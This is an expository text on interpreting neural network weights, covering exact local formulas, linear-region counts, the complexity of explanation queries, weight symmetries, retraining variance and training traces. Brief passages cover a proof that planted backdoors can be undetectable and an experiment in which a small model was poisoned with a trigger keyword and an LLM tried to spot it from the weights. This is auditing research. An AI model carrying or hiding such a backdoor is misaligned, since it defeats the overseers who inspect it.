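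However, the published algorithm leaves out the constant. It takes only the weight matrices, and Oh's worked examples contain no biases. On the thermometer network at (3, 1), the algorithm gives contributions of 3 and −1, which add up to 2, but the output is 1. The difference is the output bias, which sets the alarm's threshold.

Listing the constant as a separate item would solve this problem, but spreading it over the inputs in proportion to their contributions would not. With an output bias of −10, the output is −8, and scaling the contributions to add up to −8 gives −12 and 4. The higher reading would then seem to keep the alarm silent.

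With other activation functions, Oh's ratio doesn't match the slope. A tanh unit with a sum of 2 outputs about 0.96, so the ratio is 0.48, but the slope is only 0.07. The contributions still add up, but they greatly overstate the effect of a small change in an input.

Even with ReLU, contributions depend on where the zero is on an input's scale. Readings of 23 and 21 produce the same alarm as 3 and 1, but the contributions are 23 and −21 instead of 3 and −1. An input of 0 always contributes nothing, so if a patient has no record of self-harm, the self-harm columns contribute zero, even if the lack of a record is the main reason for a low risk score.

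Oh tested the method on a network that predicts Boston house prices with an average error of about $2,330. For one house, the network predicted $29,060. The contributions added up to this amount, but the number of rooms alone contributed $71,670. That figure makes sense only in comparison with a house that has the fewest rooms in the data, which became 0 when Oh rescaled the inputs to run from 0 to 1. The comparison also assumes that the same units would stay active for that house.

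A variable named "b" also contributed $20,610 to the predicted price. It equals 1,000 × (s − 0.63)², where s is the proportion of Black residents in the town. Its value for this house was 396.9, which corresponds to a town with no Black residents. An auditor would want to know that this variable adds so much to the predicted price. The calculation shows the amount, but someone who saw only the name "b" would not know that the variable is based on race.

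In a further test, Oh trained a second network to imitate a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The second network's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the forest's. For the same house, the number of rooms now lowered the predicted price instead of raising it. Oh infers that the forest and the original network use different rules, but the reversal may come from the second network itself, since similar predictions do not prove that it treats the number of rooms as the forest does.

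These tests support only a narrow version of the claim. The method gives the same answer each time and uses the network's own calculation. Oh contrasts it with two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, whose results can vary with random sampling. LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs near one input, and SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs by a rule from game theory. But a correct total is weak evidence for an explanation, because infinitely many sets of contributions have the same total. Checking the total is more useful for catching arithmetic errors. For example, Oh's supplement, *Algorithm 1 (NNexplainer) Example*, lists the third contribution as 0.315, but only 0.135 gives the stated total of 0.229.

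The method does not yet cover images, text or interactions between inputs, as Oh acknowledges. Interactions matter even for a single prediction. In the two-drug network from the previous section, y = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), the hidden unit is inactive for a patient who takes neither drug, so the exact formula for this patient is y = 0, with coefficients of zero for both drugs. The formula is correct, but a doctor could easily conclude from it that the drugs are harmless, when taking both would raise the output to 1.

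### Where the formula stops holding

The formula x1 − x2 − 1 holds only while the first reading is at least as high as the second, so an explanation needs to include that condition as well as the coefficients. If the first reading falls from 3 while the second stays at 1, the output falls too, and the alarm clears at 2, as the formula predicts. When the first reading reaches −1, the formula gives −3, but the network outputs 1 and the alarm has gone off again, because the second reading is now higher by 2.

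Chu and colleagues prove that such conditions are always linear inequalities, because each hidden unit's sum is a linear formula of the inputs and the sign of that sum determines whether a ReLU unit is on or off. Together, the inequalities define a region with flat sides and no dents (a convex polytope), and the network applies the same formula to every input in it. If two patients are in the same region, so is anyone whose values lie on the straight line between theirs.

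Their method, OpenBox, computes the formula and the inequalities for each region that contains a training example. They tested it on networks that distinguish ankle boots from bags and coats from pullovers in images of 784 pixels. The formulas reproduced the networks' predictions on every image tested. The predictions of LIME's simple models differed from the networks', and the differences were large for coats and pullovers. For about half of the images, the most similar other image had exactly the same explanation.

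An exact formula can still be hard to read. When Chu and colleagues displayed the coefficients as pictures, those for boots and bags highlighted recognizable parts, such as the heel. But they describe the coefficients of the more accurate network for coats and pullovers as "cluttered" and possibly hard to understand. The pictures also leave out the conditions under which the formula applies. Each of the network's ten hidden units adds a condition with up to 784 coefficients, although some conditions are redundant.

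### How many formulas a network contains

One region is enough to explain one prediction, but explaining the whole network requires every region. A network with N hidden ReLU units has at most 2^N patterns of active and inactive units. The two image networks each had ten hidden units, so 1,024 patterns were possible, but the 8,000 training images produced only 78 in one network and 23 in the other. A network with two inputs and 22 hidden units produced 266 of about 4.2 million possible patterns on 20,000 training points. These counts exclude regions that contain no training examples, and a new input could fall into one.

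Depth can make the number of regions grow quickly. Suppose an input x between 0 and 1 feeds two hidden units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 0.5), with output weights of 2 and −4. Their weighted sum rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so it has two straight pieces. Feeding that sum into a second pair of units with the same weights folds each piece in two, making four. Ten pairs in a row give 1,024 pieces from only 20 hidden units. Twenty units side by side in one layer can give at most 21, because each unit adds at most one kink.

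*On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) proves that the number of patterns in a network with m inputs and n hidden layers of k units each grows no faster than k^(mn). The number of patterns in the folding network grows at this rate, but its weights are carefully chosen, and training seldom seems to find similar ones.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019) studied the typical number of regions instead of the maximum in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*. They proved that, under reasonable assumptions about the random weights and biases, the average number of regions in a given volume of input space is at most about (T × N)^m / m!, where N is the number of hidden units, m is the number of inputs and T is a constant. Depth does not appear in this limit. They then trained networks to recognize handwritten digits and counted the regions on flat two-dimensional slices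 through the input space. The count started near N²/2 and changed little during training. By this estimate, a network with three layers of 20 units has about 1,800 regions on a slice, compared with more than a billion billion possible activation patterns.

The limit above is less reassuring for many clinical models because it applies only when a network has at least as many hidden units as inputs. For a ReLU network the size of the suicide-risk model, with 62 inputs and 20 hidden units, Hanin and Rolnick's limit is 2^20 per unit of volume, which rules out very little. In *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks*, Serra and Ramalingam (2018) consider it prohibitive to count every region and estimate the number by sampling.

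If there are few regions, a decision tree can show them all. The tree for the thermometer network tests only whether the first reading is higher than the second. If it is, the output is x1 − x2 − 1, and otherwise it is x2 − x1 − 1. This tree is a complete and readable explanation of the network.

Monke and colleagues similarly convert larger networks into equivalent trees. Each level of the tree tests whether one hidden unit is active, so the number of possible branches doubles with every ReLU unit, and each test uses a weighted sum of many inputs. They concede that the trees may be too complex to understand, and that image tasks may still be too large for the method. They therefore summarize the tree as importance scores for one prediction, a region or the whole dataset. Unlike the scores in the previous section, these use the correct set of active units, but a summary over many regions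 can again hide that an input's effect changes sign.

### What would change the decision, and which inputs are enough for it

A patient or loan applicant is more likely to ask what would have changed the decision than to ask for its coefficients. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies how much computation answering such questions takes for different types of model with yes/no inputs and a yes/no output.

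Suppose a hospital's rule flags a patient if 3a + 2b + 2c + d is at least 4, where each letter is 1 if the patient has a certain condition and 0 otherwise. One patient has conditions a and b, for a total of 5. Barceló and colleagues' four queries then have the following answers:

- *Minimum change required* asks for the smallest number of inputs whose reversal would change the decision. Here it is one, because without condition a the total is 2.
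- *Minimum sufficient reason* asks for the smallest set of the patient's inputs that guarantees the decision, whatever the others are. Here it consists of a and b. Condition a alone is not enough.
- *Check sufficient reason* asks whether a proposed set really guarantees the decision.
- *Count completions* asks how many ways of filling in the unknown inputs lead to a flag. If we know only that the patient has a, the answer is 7 of 8.

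The table compares a linear model, a free binary decision diagram and a multilayer ReLU network. The decision diagram is a flow chart that tests one input at a time and never tests the same input twice on one path. Decision trees are a special case.

| Query | Linear model | Decision diagram | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | fast | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
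| Check sufficient reason | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| Count completions | #P-complete | fast | #P-complete |

"Fast" means that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Nobody knows a method that is fast in every case for NP-complete problems, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, although a correct "yes" is quick to confirm given the right example. The same is true of coNP-complete problems, except that a correct "no" is quick to confirm. Here, the "no" can be confirmed with a single patient who has the proposed set of inputs but gets a different decision. Computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than these, and that counting problems in the class #P are even harder.

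For a linear model, the first two queries are easy because each input always changes the total by the same amount. A program can rank the inputs by how strongly they support the decision and work down the list. This method fails in general for networks with hidden units, because one input's effect may depend on the others. ReLU units can also act as logic gates. The two-drug unit ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) computes "and", and ReLU(1 − x) computes "not". Multilayer networks can therefore represent any logical formula, so finding what would change their output can amount to solving an arbitrary logic puzzle.

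The results mostly support the common belief that linear models and decision trees are easier to explain than neural networks, but they don't give a single ranking. The minimum sufficient reason is hard to find even for an ordinary decision tree. Exact counting is as hard for linear models as for multilayer networks, although a fast method can approximate the count for linear models. Barceló and colleagues also find that deeper networks are harder to explain than shallow ones. If an unproven conjecture holds and the weights have limited precision, the minimum change is harder to compute for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6.

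Two later papers extend the comparison. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) studies statements such as "you would have been refused even if your income had been higher", and also finds them easier to compute for linear models and decision diagrams than for multilayer networks. *Hard to Explain* (2024) considers explanations that may use only realistic inputs. This restriction is sensible, since it doesn't help to learn that an impossible medical record would have led to a different decision. But if a neural network is used to determine which inputs are realistic, the queries above can become as hard to answer for a simple model as for a neural network.

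### Answers for a particular network

These are all worst-case results. Under standard assumptions, no method is fast for every network, but a given hospital's network may be easy to analyse. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and they do not claim that computational complexity measures whether people understand a model.

In the suicide-risk network, there are 36,050 ways to change one, two or three of a patient's 60 yes/no entries. Each takes 730 multiplications to test, so testing them all takes about 26 million, which a laptop can do easily. If three or fewer changes are enough to move the patient across a chosen risk threshold, this search would find the smallest change that does so, without needing the weights.

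Sufficient reasons are much harder to check this way. A claim that five of the entries guarantee a high-risk score for a patient of a given age and sex must hold for all of the roughly 36 million billion combinations of the other 55. The weights help here because a program can use them to rule out many combinations at once.

For example, suppose the thermometer network receives readings of 3 and 1, but each thermometer may be wrong by up to 0.2 degrees. The first hidden unit's sum is then between 1.6 and 2.4, and the second unit's sum is always negative. The output is therefore between 0.6 and 1.4, so the alarm goes off whatever the errors are within that limit. This covers infinitely many inputs, so no finite number of black-box tests could prove it without further assumptions about the network.

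In larger networks the calculated ranges tend to become too wide, because they allow combinations of unit outputs that can never occur together. The result may be inconclusive even if the claim is true. An exact method can split the problem according to which units are active, but each undecided unit may double the number of cases. This growth also causes the scaling problems that Monke and colleagues report.

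Inspection also has limits that patience cannot overcome. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can find certain deliberately planted flaws, even given a complete description of the model.

### What the intermediate steps represent

Multiplying the weight matrices together removes the hidden layers from the explanation, so different networks can have the same formula for a prediction. For the readings 3 and 1, the thermometer network and the broken alarm y = ReLU(x1 − x2) − 1 both reduce to y = x1 − x2 − 1. The broken alarm lacks the thermometer network's second hidden unit, so it never goes off when the second reading is higher. The missing unit doesn't change the formula at (3, 1) because it is inactive there in the working network.

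The doctor in the sepsis example has a similar problem. A blood test might have a large positive coefficient in the exact formula. That coefficient could come from a hidden unit that combines several early signs of decline, or from one that responds to the hospital's habit of ordering the test for patients whom staff already consider very ill. To tell which, the doctor would need to know what the hidden units respond to across many patients, which the formula for one patient does not show.

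## Different weights for the same function, and what the initial weights add

At readings of 3 and 1, the working alarm and the broken one have the same formula, although they are different functions. Conversely, two networks can give the same output for every input even though their weights look quite different. This matters for the third premise, that the numbers reflect the function a network computes and not accidents of how its training went. If we can change a weight without changing any output, its old value was a fact only about one way of writing the function down.

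### Rewrites that change weights but no output

The simplest rewrite reorders the hidden units. In the thermometer network, the weights into h1 are 1 and −1, and those into h2 are −1 and 1. If we swap the two units along with their output weights, the alarm works exactly as before, but the first hidden unit no longer measures how far the first reading exceeds the second. Ten hidden units have 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders. Each hidden layer can be reordered separately, so the numbers multiply in deeper networks, as *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) notes.

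In a network with tanh, flipping the signs of a hidden unit's incoming weights, bias and output weights also leaves the function unchanged, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Suppose a hidden unit has a weight of 2 for smoking (1 for a smoker, 0 otherwise), a bias of −1 and an output weight of 3. The unit adds 3 × tanh(1) = 2.28 to the output for a smoker and −2.28 for a non-smoker. With a weight of −2, a bias of 1 and an output weight of −3, it adds the same amounts, so smoking still raises the output even though its weight is now negative.

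Sussmann proved in 1992 that a tanh network with one hidden layer has no other rewrites, provided that none of its units is redundant. A unit is redundant if all its incoming or all its outgoing weights are zero, or if another unit has the same incoming weights and bias, possibly with all signs reversed. *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues, 2026) gives a new proof and adds that the result also holds for the logistic sigmoid, another common activation function. With n hidden units there are 2^n choices of sign and n! orders, so 2^n × n! settings of the weights and biases compute the same function. That makes 8 settings for two units and about 3.7 billion for ten. The suicide-risk network has two layers of ten tanh units, so about 14 billion billion settings give every patient the same score.

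All these equivalent settings contain the same numbers in a different order and with some signs reversed, so the weights are less arbitrary than the counts make them look. The theorem also shows that if two such networks agree exactly on any region of inputs, however small, their weights can differ only in order and sign. Fefferman and Markel proved a similar result for tanh networks with several layers in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* (1993), under conditions that typical weights meet. According to *Neural network identifiability for a family of sigmoidal nonlinearities* (2019), the function then determines even the number of layers. The third premise is therefore nearly true for these networks.

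However, the outputs have to agree exactly. The outputs of 10 tanh(x + 0.1) − 10 tanh(x) and 1,000 tanh(x + 0.001) − 1,000 tanh(x) never differ by more than 0.04, yet the second network's output weights are a hundred times larger. Bioli and colleagues point out that networks with similar outputs need not have similar weights.

ReLU units allow a third kind of rewrite, because ReLU(10z) = 10 × ReLU(z). The rule, which *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) states for a single unit, is to multiply the incoming weights and the bias by any positive number and divide the outgoing weights by the same number. If we do this to h1 in the thermometer network with a factor of 10, we get

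h1 = ReLU(10x1 − 10x2)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

y = 0.1h1 + h2 − 1

At readings of 3 and 1, h1 is 20 instead of 2, but it still adds 2 to the sum, so y is still 1. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that each hidden unit can be rescaled by its own positive factor. Every ReLU network therefore has infinitely many settings of its weights and biases that compute the same function.

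The weights of a language model can change in even more ways without changing its function. Its attention layers determine how much each word draws on the others, and two of the weight tables in each layer affect the result only through their product. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) shows that multiplying one table by any invertible matrix can be undone by a matching change to the other. If the tables were single numbers, 2 and 3 could become 6 and 1, which have the same product. In whole tables, each new weight can be a blend of several old ones, so the model's function does not fix the value of any single entry.

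### Which statements about weights can be facts about the function

A statement about weights can be a fact about the function only if it stays true under every rewrite of the weights that leaves the function unchanged. The table shows the result of this test for six statements. In them, "this unit" means the same unit even if a rewrite changes its position in the order.

| Statement | Rewrites that can make it false |
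|---|---|
| Hidden unit 1 compares the two readings | reordering |
| The weight from smoking into this unit is positive | sign flip |
| This unit has a bias of 0.5 | sign flip, rescaling |
| This is the largest weight in the network | rescaling |
| The path from smoking through this unit has a product of 6 | none |
| This unit's sum is zero when the two readings are equal | none |

The connection-weight score passes the test because it multiplies the weights along each path and adds up the products. In the rescaled thermometer network, the first reading still scores 10 × 0.1 + (−1) × 1 = 0. Passing the test does not make the score reliable, though, since 0 is as misleading for the new weights as for the old ones.

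Whether Garson's method passes depends on which version of the formula is used. In an earlier example, inputs A and B had weights of 9 and 1 into one hidden unit and 3 and 7 into another, with output weights of 0.1 and 10. The version that keeps the output weights gives B 69% of the importance. If these are ReLU units, we can divide the first unit's incoming weights by 1,000 and raise its output weight from 0.1 to 100 without changing any prediction, but A then gets 85%. The version in which the output weights cancel gives A 60% in both cases, but only because it ignores the output weights. Adding up the absolute path products for each input and rescaling the totals to 100% would avoid both problems, giving B 69% before and after.

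Judging a weight's importance by its size fails in the same way. The smallest non-zero number in the rescaled thermometer network is the output weight of 0.1. A developer might delete it as negligible, but the alarm would then stay silent whenever the first reading was higher.

### Choosing a standard form

One reply is that these ambiguities are harmless, because people can agree on a standard form, just as they write 1/2 instead of 2/4. An early recipe for tanh networks, by Rüger and Ossen (1997), flips each unit until its bias is positive and then sorts the units by bias. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, shows that this fails when some units are redundant, and adds a first stage that removes them. Take the network

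y = 2 tanh(−x + 1) + 3 tanh(x − 1) + 4 tanh(0x + 0.5)

The third unit ignores the input and always adds 1.85, so that amount can move into the output bias. The first unit has the same incoming weight and bias as the second but with the signs reversed, so it equals −2 tanh(x − 1) and the two merge. This leaves y = tanh(x − 1) + 1.85, a network with a single hidden unit. The remaining stages flip signs to make the incoming weights positive, then sort the units. Two networks of this kind compute the same function if and only if their standard forms match, so an auditor could use the procedure to check whether a company runs a network equivalent to the one it disclosed.

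ReLU networks need a rule for scale as well, such as scaling each unit's incoming weights to have length 1. *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) describes a standard form for comparing many ReLU networks. This form removes differences in scale exactly, but differences in order only approximately, because it matches each network's units to those of a reference network and the available matching methods are approximate. Sorting units by bias would be exact, but a tiny change in one bias could reverse the order of two units whose biases are nearly equal.

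Deeper ReLU networks also have equivalences that no reordering or rescaling removes. Suppose one ReLU unit feeds another:

ReLU(ReLU(x) − 5) = ReLU(ReLU(x + 2) − 7)

Both sides are zero up to x = 5 and equal x − 5 beyond it, but the biases are 0 and −5 on the left and 2 and −7 on the right. The first unit switches on at x = 0 on the left and at x = −2 on the right. This difference doesn't affect the output, because the second unit is inactive at both points.

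*The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) studies how a later layer can hide part of an earlier one in this way. It gives a complete description and a fast test for whether two networks are equivalent, but only for a restricted design with two hidden layers. It also constructs networks that have hidden freedom as a whole, although no pair of neighbouring layers has any on its own. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) estimates how common such freedom is in networks with random weights. The chance that a network has no hidden freedom falls with depth, and rises when the number of inputs and the width of the layers grow together.

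Designers can reduce the number of weight settings that give the same function by changing the architecture before training. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) discusses such changes. One removes selected connections, so that units with different connections can no longer be swapped without changing the function.

A standard form makes the numbers comparable, but the choice of form is still a convention. Rüger and Ossen's rule requires flipping the unit with a weight of 2 for smoking and a bias of −1, so the disclosed weight for smoking is −2. Anyone who reads that sign without checking the output weight will get the effect of smoking backwards.

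### Retraining usually changes the function too

Unlike a rewrite, training the same architecture again from other initial weights can change the function that the network computes. De Oña and Garrido's 50 networks of bus passengers' satisfaction, for example, did not all compute the same function. An explanation may therefore reasonably change after retraining, although it should stay the same under a rewrite.

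However, part of the difference between two training runs is only the order of their hidden units. If we average the thermometer network with its own reordered copy, weight by weight, the weights into both hidden units become zero and the alarm never goes off. Matching up the units before averaging gives us the original network. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which researchers used such matching to merge networks from separate training runs. Anyone who compares the raw weights of two retrained networks without first matching their units will overestimate how much the networks differ.

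Ordinary tests can miss the differences that remain. Suppose the second thermometer never read higher than the first in the training or test data. Then the working alarm and the broken one get the same test results, and the initial weights may determine which of them training produces. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on test data but behave differently elsewhere.

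In one experiment, they trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. The classifiers' accuracies had a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points on the standard test images and about 2.4 points on pixelated versions. They found the same pattern in medical models. For example, the results of models that detect eye disease in photographs varied more between seeds when the photographs came from a type of camera that was missing from the training data.

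The variation can be much larger for a specific skill. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020), in *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together*, trained a language model 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on the usual test was always between 83.6% and 84.8%. But accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor".

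Later work qualifies this for data like the training data. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets and Distributions* (Jordan, 2023) found that differences in test accuracy between runs of standard image classifiers mostly reflect which examples happen to be in the test set. The runs would be almost equally accurate on the whole population of similar images, but they still make different mistakes. So when a person asks about a single decision, a faithful explanation of the network in use may be correct even though an equally accurate network would have decided otherwise.

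### What the initial weights add to the learned ones

When training moves the thermometer network's output bias to −1, the alarm works the same way whether the bias started at 0 or 5. Someone who has the learned weights therefore doesn't need the initial ones to calculate the network's predictions.

The initial weights help another team repeat the training. To repeat it exactly, the team also needs the data, the order of the training examples, the training settings and any other random choices. Even then, small rounding differences between computers can grow. If the team has the same software, the random seed may be enough to regenerate the initial weights.

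Subtracting the initial weights from the learned ones also gives the amount that training changed each weight. If two weights start at 0.82 and −0.30 and end at 0.83 and 0.10, training changed the second far more, even though the first is still larger. Each unit keeps its place during training, so this comparison doesn't need the matching that separate runs require. But the size of a change describes training and not the trained network's computation, because the forward pass multiplies an input by the full 0.83 rather than by the 0.01 that training added.

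Part of a weight's size may also be left over from the initial weights. For a ReLU unit, the sum of the squares of its incoming weights and bias, minus the sum of the squares of its outgoing weights, stays constant throughout training if gradient descent takes very small steps and there is no penalty on large weights. This is because rescaling a unit doesn't change the network's error, so the error has no slope in that direction. (Zhao and colleagues review such conserved quantities.) For h1 in the original thermometer network the difference is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and in the rescaled one it is 100 + 100 − 0.01 = 199.99. Training that starts with a difference of 1 can therefore reach the first version but not the second, although both work as the same alarm.

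### Lazy training and lottery tickets

In some networks, nearly all of each learned weight comes from its initial value. Theorists found that very wide networks can fit their training data while their weights barely change, which Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2019), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call lazy training. Suppose n hidden units each output 1 or −1 for some input, the output weights are about 1 in size, and the network divides the weighted sum by √n, as theorists often assume. To raise the output by 1, each output weight has to change by only 1/√n in the right direction, which is 0.1 for 100 units and 0.001 for a million. The n changes add up to √n, and dividing by √n gives 1.

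Someone given only the learned weights of such a network would see little but random numbers. Subtracting the initial weights would isolate what training contributed. When the changes are this small, the output is approximately the initial network's output plus the sum, over all weights, of each weight's change multiplied by the output's initial slope with respect to that weight.

Chizat and colleagues showed that laziness comes from the scale of a network's output, not from width as such, so they could make other networks lazy by changing it. Doing this to standard image classifiers made them perform worse, and the researchers concluded that lazy training is unlikely to explain neural networks' successes on difficult tasks. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning versus Kernel Learning*, later found that standard networks develop useful new features within the first few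 passes through the training data, which a fully lazy network would not do. For most networks in use, then, the learned weights are more than a small correction to the initial ones.

In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2019) proposed that a large random network contains a small subnetwork that, trained alone from its own initial weights, learns about as well as the whole network. They found these "winning tickets" by training a network, deleting the smallest weights, resetting the remaining weights to their initial values and training again. In several networks for recognizing digits and small photographs, tickets with less than 10–20% of the weights matched the full network's accuracy. When they gave the same connections new random weights, the subnetworks learned more slowly and ended up less accurate, so the combination of connections and initial values seemed to matter.

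Later findings narrowed the hypothesis. *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) found no advantage for the original initial weights when using the best learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) reported that in larger networks the method works only if the surviving weights are reset to their values from early in training, not to their initial values. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (Zhou, Lan and colleagues, 2019) found that the signs of the initial weights mattered more than their sizes. It also reported 86% accuracy on handwritten digits from choosing which random weights to delete, without training the remaining ones.

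If the lottery ticket hypothesis holds for a network, its initial weights help explain why training succeeded, but not why the trained network flagged a particular patient. Two networks with the same learned weights flag the same patients, even if their initial weights differed.

### Traces of training in the learned weights

The learned weights contain evidence of how a network was trained, even without the initial weights. In *Classifying the classifier*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) trained 16,000 small image classifiers with randomly chosen settings and saved each at 20 points during training. They then trained other networks, called meta-classifiers, to infer the settings from the weights alone. The meta-classifiers could identify the dataset, the training algorithm, the activation function and the type of initial weights fairly accurately, but not the batch size, which is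 the number of examples per training step.

A random stretch of 5,000 consecutive weights, about 5% of an average network, was often enough to detect how the network was trained. In these stretches, the type of initial weights was generally easier to detect than anything else, including the dataset. Weights in the layers nearest the input and the output moved away from their initial values fastest. Most of the evidence about the training algorithm was in the biases of the early layers. So two networks that learned from the same images can have recognizably different weights because their developers used different training algorithms. These networks were small, but the result is direct evidence that not every regularity in the weights was learned from the data.

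Some traces can be derived from the rule for gradient descent. An input that is always 0 during training, like Chen's constant 0, keeps its initial weights unless a penalty on large weights shrinks them. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, a study from the Alan Turing Institute, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) saw this effect in networks that play simple video games on a 10-by-10 grid. If a type of object never appeared in a cell, the weights for that type in that cell kept their small initial values. A map of the weights' sizes was therefore close to a record of where objects had appeared during training, such as the row along which a paddle moves.

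A trace like this is easy to misread. Goworek and colleagues trained two small language models and poisoned one to produce gibberish after a trigger keyword. They asked GPT-6 Astra, a large language model from OpenAI, to find the poisoned model by reading the weights. Astra noticed that the weights for some rare tokens (the units of text a language model processes) still looked untrained in the clean model but not in the poisoned one. It picked the right model in all ten runs, but took these tokens to be the trigger. They probably came from the gibberish, which the researchers had drawn from the whole vocabulary. Astra could tell from the weights that training had involved these tokens, but not what role they had played.

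In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 inferred how long an image classifier had been trained by reading its weights as text. The classifier used batch normalization, which keeps a running estimate of each signal's variance. The estimate starts at 1, and each training step replaces it with 0.9 times the old value plus 0.1 times the variance in the current batch. If a signal hardly varies, the estimate after three steps is about 0.9³ = 0.729. Claude found values near 0.729 and correctly inferred about three steps; Ahmed had stopped training after three. In that network, 99.1% of the first-layer weights were still within their initial range.

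Another inference relied on the differences between the weights on the three colour channels. In a greyscale image the red, green and blue values are equal, so these weights receive the same gradients and the differences between them stay as they were at the start. With the usual initial range for these networks, the differences can't exceed 0.385. Claude found no larger difference in networks trained on greyscale characters and correctly ruled out colour images. But the evidence was weaker than it looked, since Ahmed found differences of at most 0.383 in two networks trained on colour photographs of food. One of those networks had barely moved from its initial weights.

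Such traces help an auditor check a developer's claims about training, but they reveal little about what the network's outputs mean. Claude got the number of training steps right for networks whose classes it could not identify, and it gave confident but wrong class names for a much better-trained network.

A weight's history can still matter to someone judging the network's reasons for a decision. Suppose a risk network has an input for a rare drug that nobody in the training data took, and the drug's weight is still 0.15, its initial value. When the first patient on the drug arrives, that weight pushes the score just over the threshold. The drug is a true reason for the flag, because the network would not have flagged the same patient without it. But only the weight's history shows that 0.15 is a random number that was not learned from any patient's outcome, which gives the doctor grounds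 to disregard the flag.

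## Why a single weight in a deep network rarely has a meaning of its own

Anyone can see which drug an input weight applies to, even if the drug is so rare that the weight may be left over from initialization. A weight between two hidden units has no such label at either end. The fourth premise is that weights between hidden units, singly or in small groups, still have roles that a person can describe. Researchers have found such roles in a few networks.

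### Filters and curve detectors

When researchers display an image classifier's first-layer weights as small pictures, many of the pictures show Gabor filters, striped patterns that respond to edges at a particular angle. *Curve Detectors*, an article about units in an image classifier, reports wide agreement that such filters often form in the first layer. Researchers disagree about whether units in later layers also respond to things a person could name.

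Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argue in *Zoom In* that the individual units of a network usually do have a meaning. They studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and found a family of units that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own angle. When they slowly rotated a photograph that activated one of these units, that unit stopped responding and the unit for the next angle started.

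They then looked at the weights into these units from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. Each pair of units has a 5-by-5 grid of weights, one for each nearby position in the image. If both units respond most strongly to the same angle, the large positive weights in the grid form a curve at that angle. The later unit therefore responds when the earlier unit detects short pieces of curve all along a longer curve. Weights from detectors for the opposite angle are negative along the same line, and the whole pattern rotates with the later unit's angle.

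If this account is right, a person should be able to write down working weights without training the network. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built artificial curve detectors this way in *Curve Circuits*. The detectors responded to synthetic curves of many radii and angles approximately as InceptionV1's own units do. This is better evidence for the account than a suggestive picture, because weights based on a mistaken account would probably not have worked.

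Olah, Cammarata and colleagues say they do not understand the role of many smaller weights, and their grids multiply two layers of weights together while ignoring a ReLU between them. The weight in one corner of a grid means little alone. It makes sense as part of a curve, and only to someone who already knows what the units it connects respond to.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, recovered the whole algorithm a network had learned. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, like addition on a clock with 113 hours. The network first memorized the 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs it was trained on, and much later learned to add the other pairs almost perfectly.

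The algorithm is easier to follow on an ordinary clock, where 9 + 5 = 2:

1. Turn each number into an angle. At 30° per hour, 9 becomes A = 270° and 5 becomes B = 150°. The network's first table of weights supplies the sine and cosine of each angle.
2. Add the angles by means of two identities, cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B. The sum is 420°, which points in the same direction as 60°. The middle layers do this step.
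3. Score every possible answer, with angle C, by cos(A + B − C). This equals cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C, so the final weights only have to contain the cosine and sine of each answer's angle. The answer 2, at 60°, scores 1, and the answer 3, at 90°, scores 0.87.
4. Repeat this with other angles per hour and add up the scores. If we include 150° per hour, the answer 2 has a total of 2 and no other answer has more than 1.

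Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network used five such angles, or frequencies. When they broke the first table of weights down into waves, only six frequencies had a noticeable size, and the later layers used five of them. Ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced the table of weights from the hidden units to the answers with an error below 0.55% of the table's size. For 433 of the 512 hidden units, a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in the unit's output.

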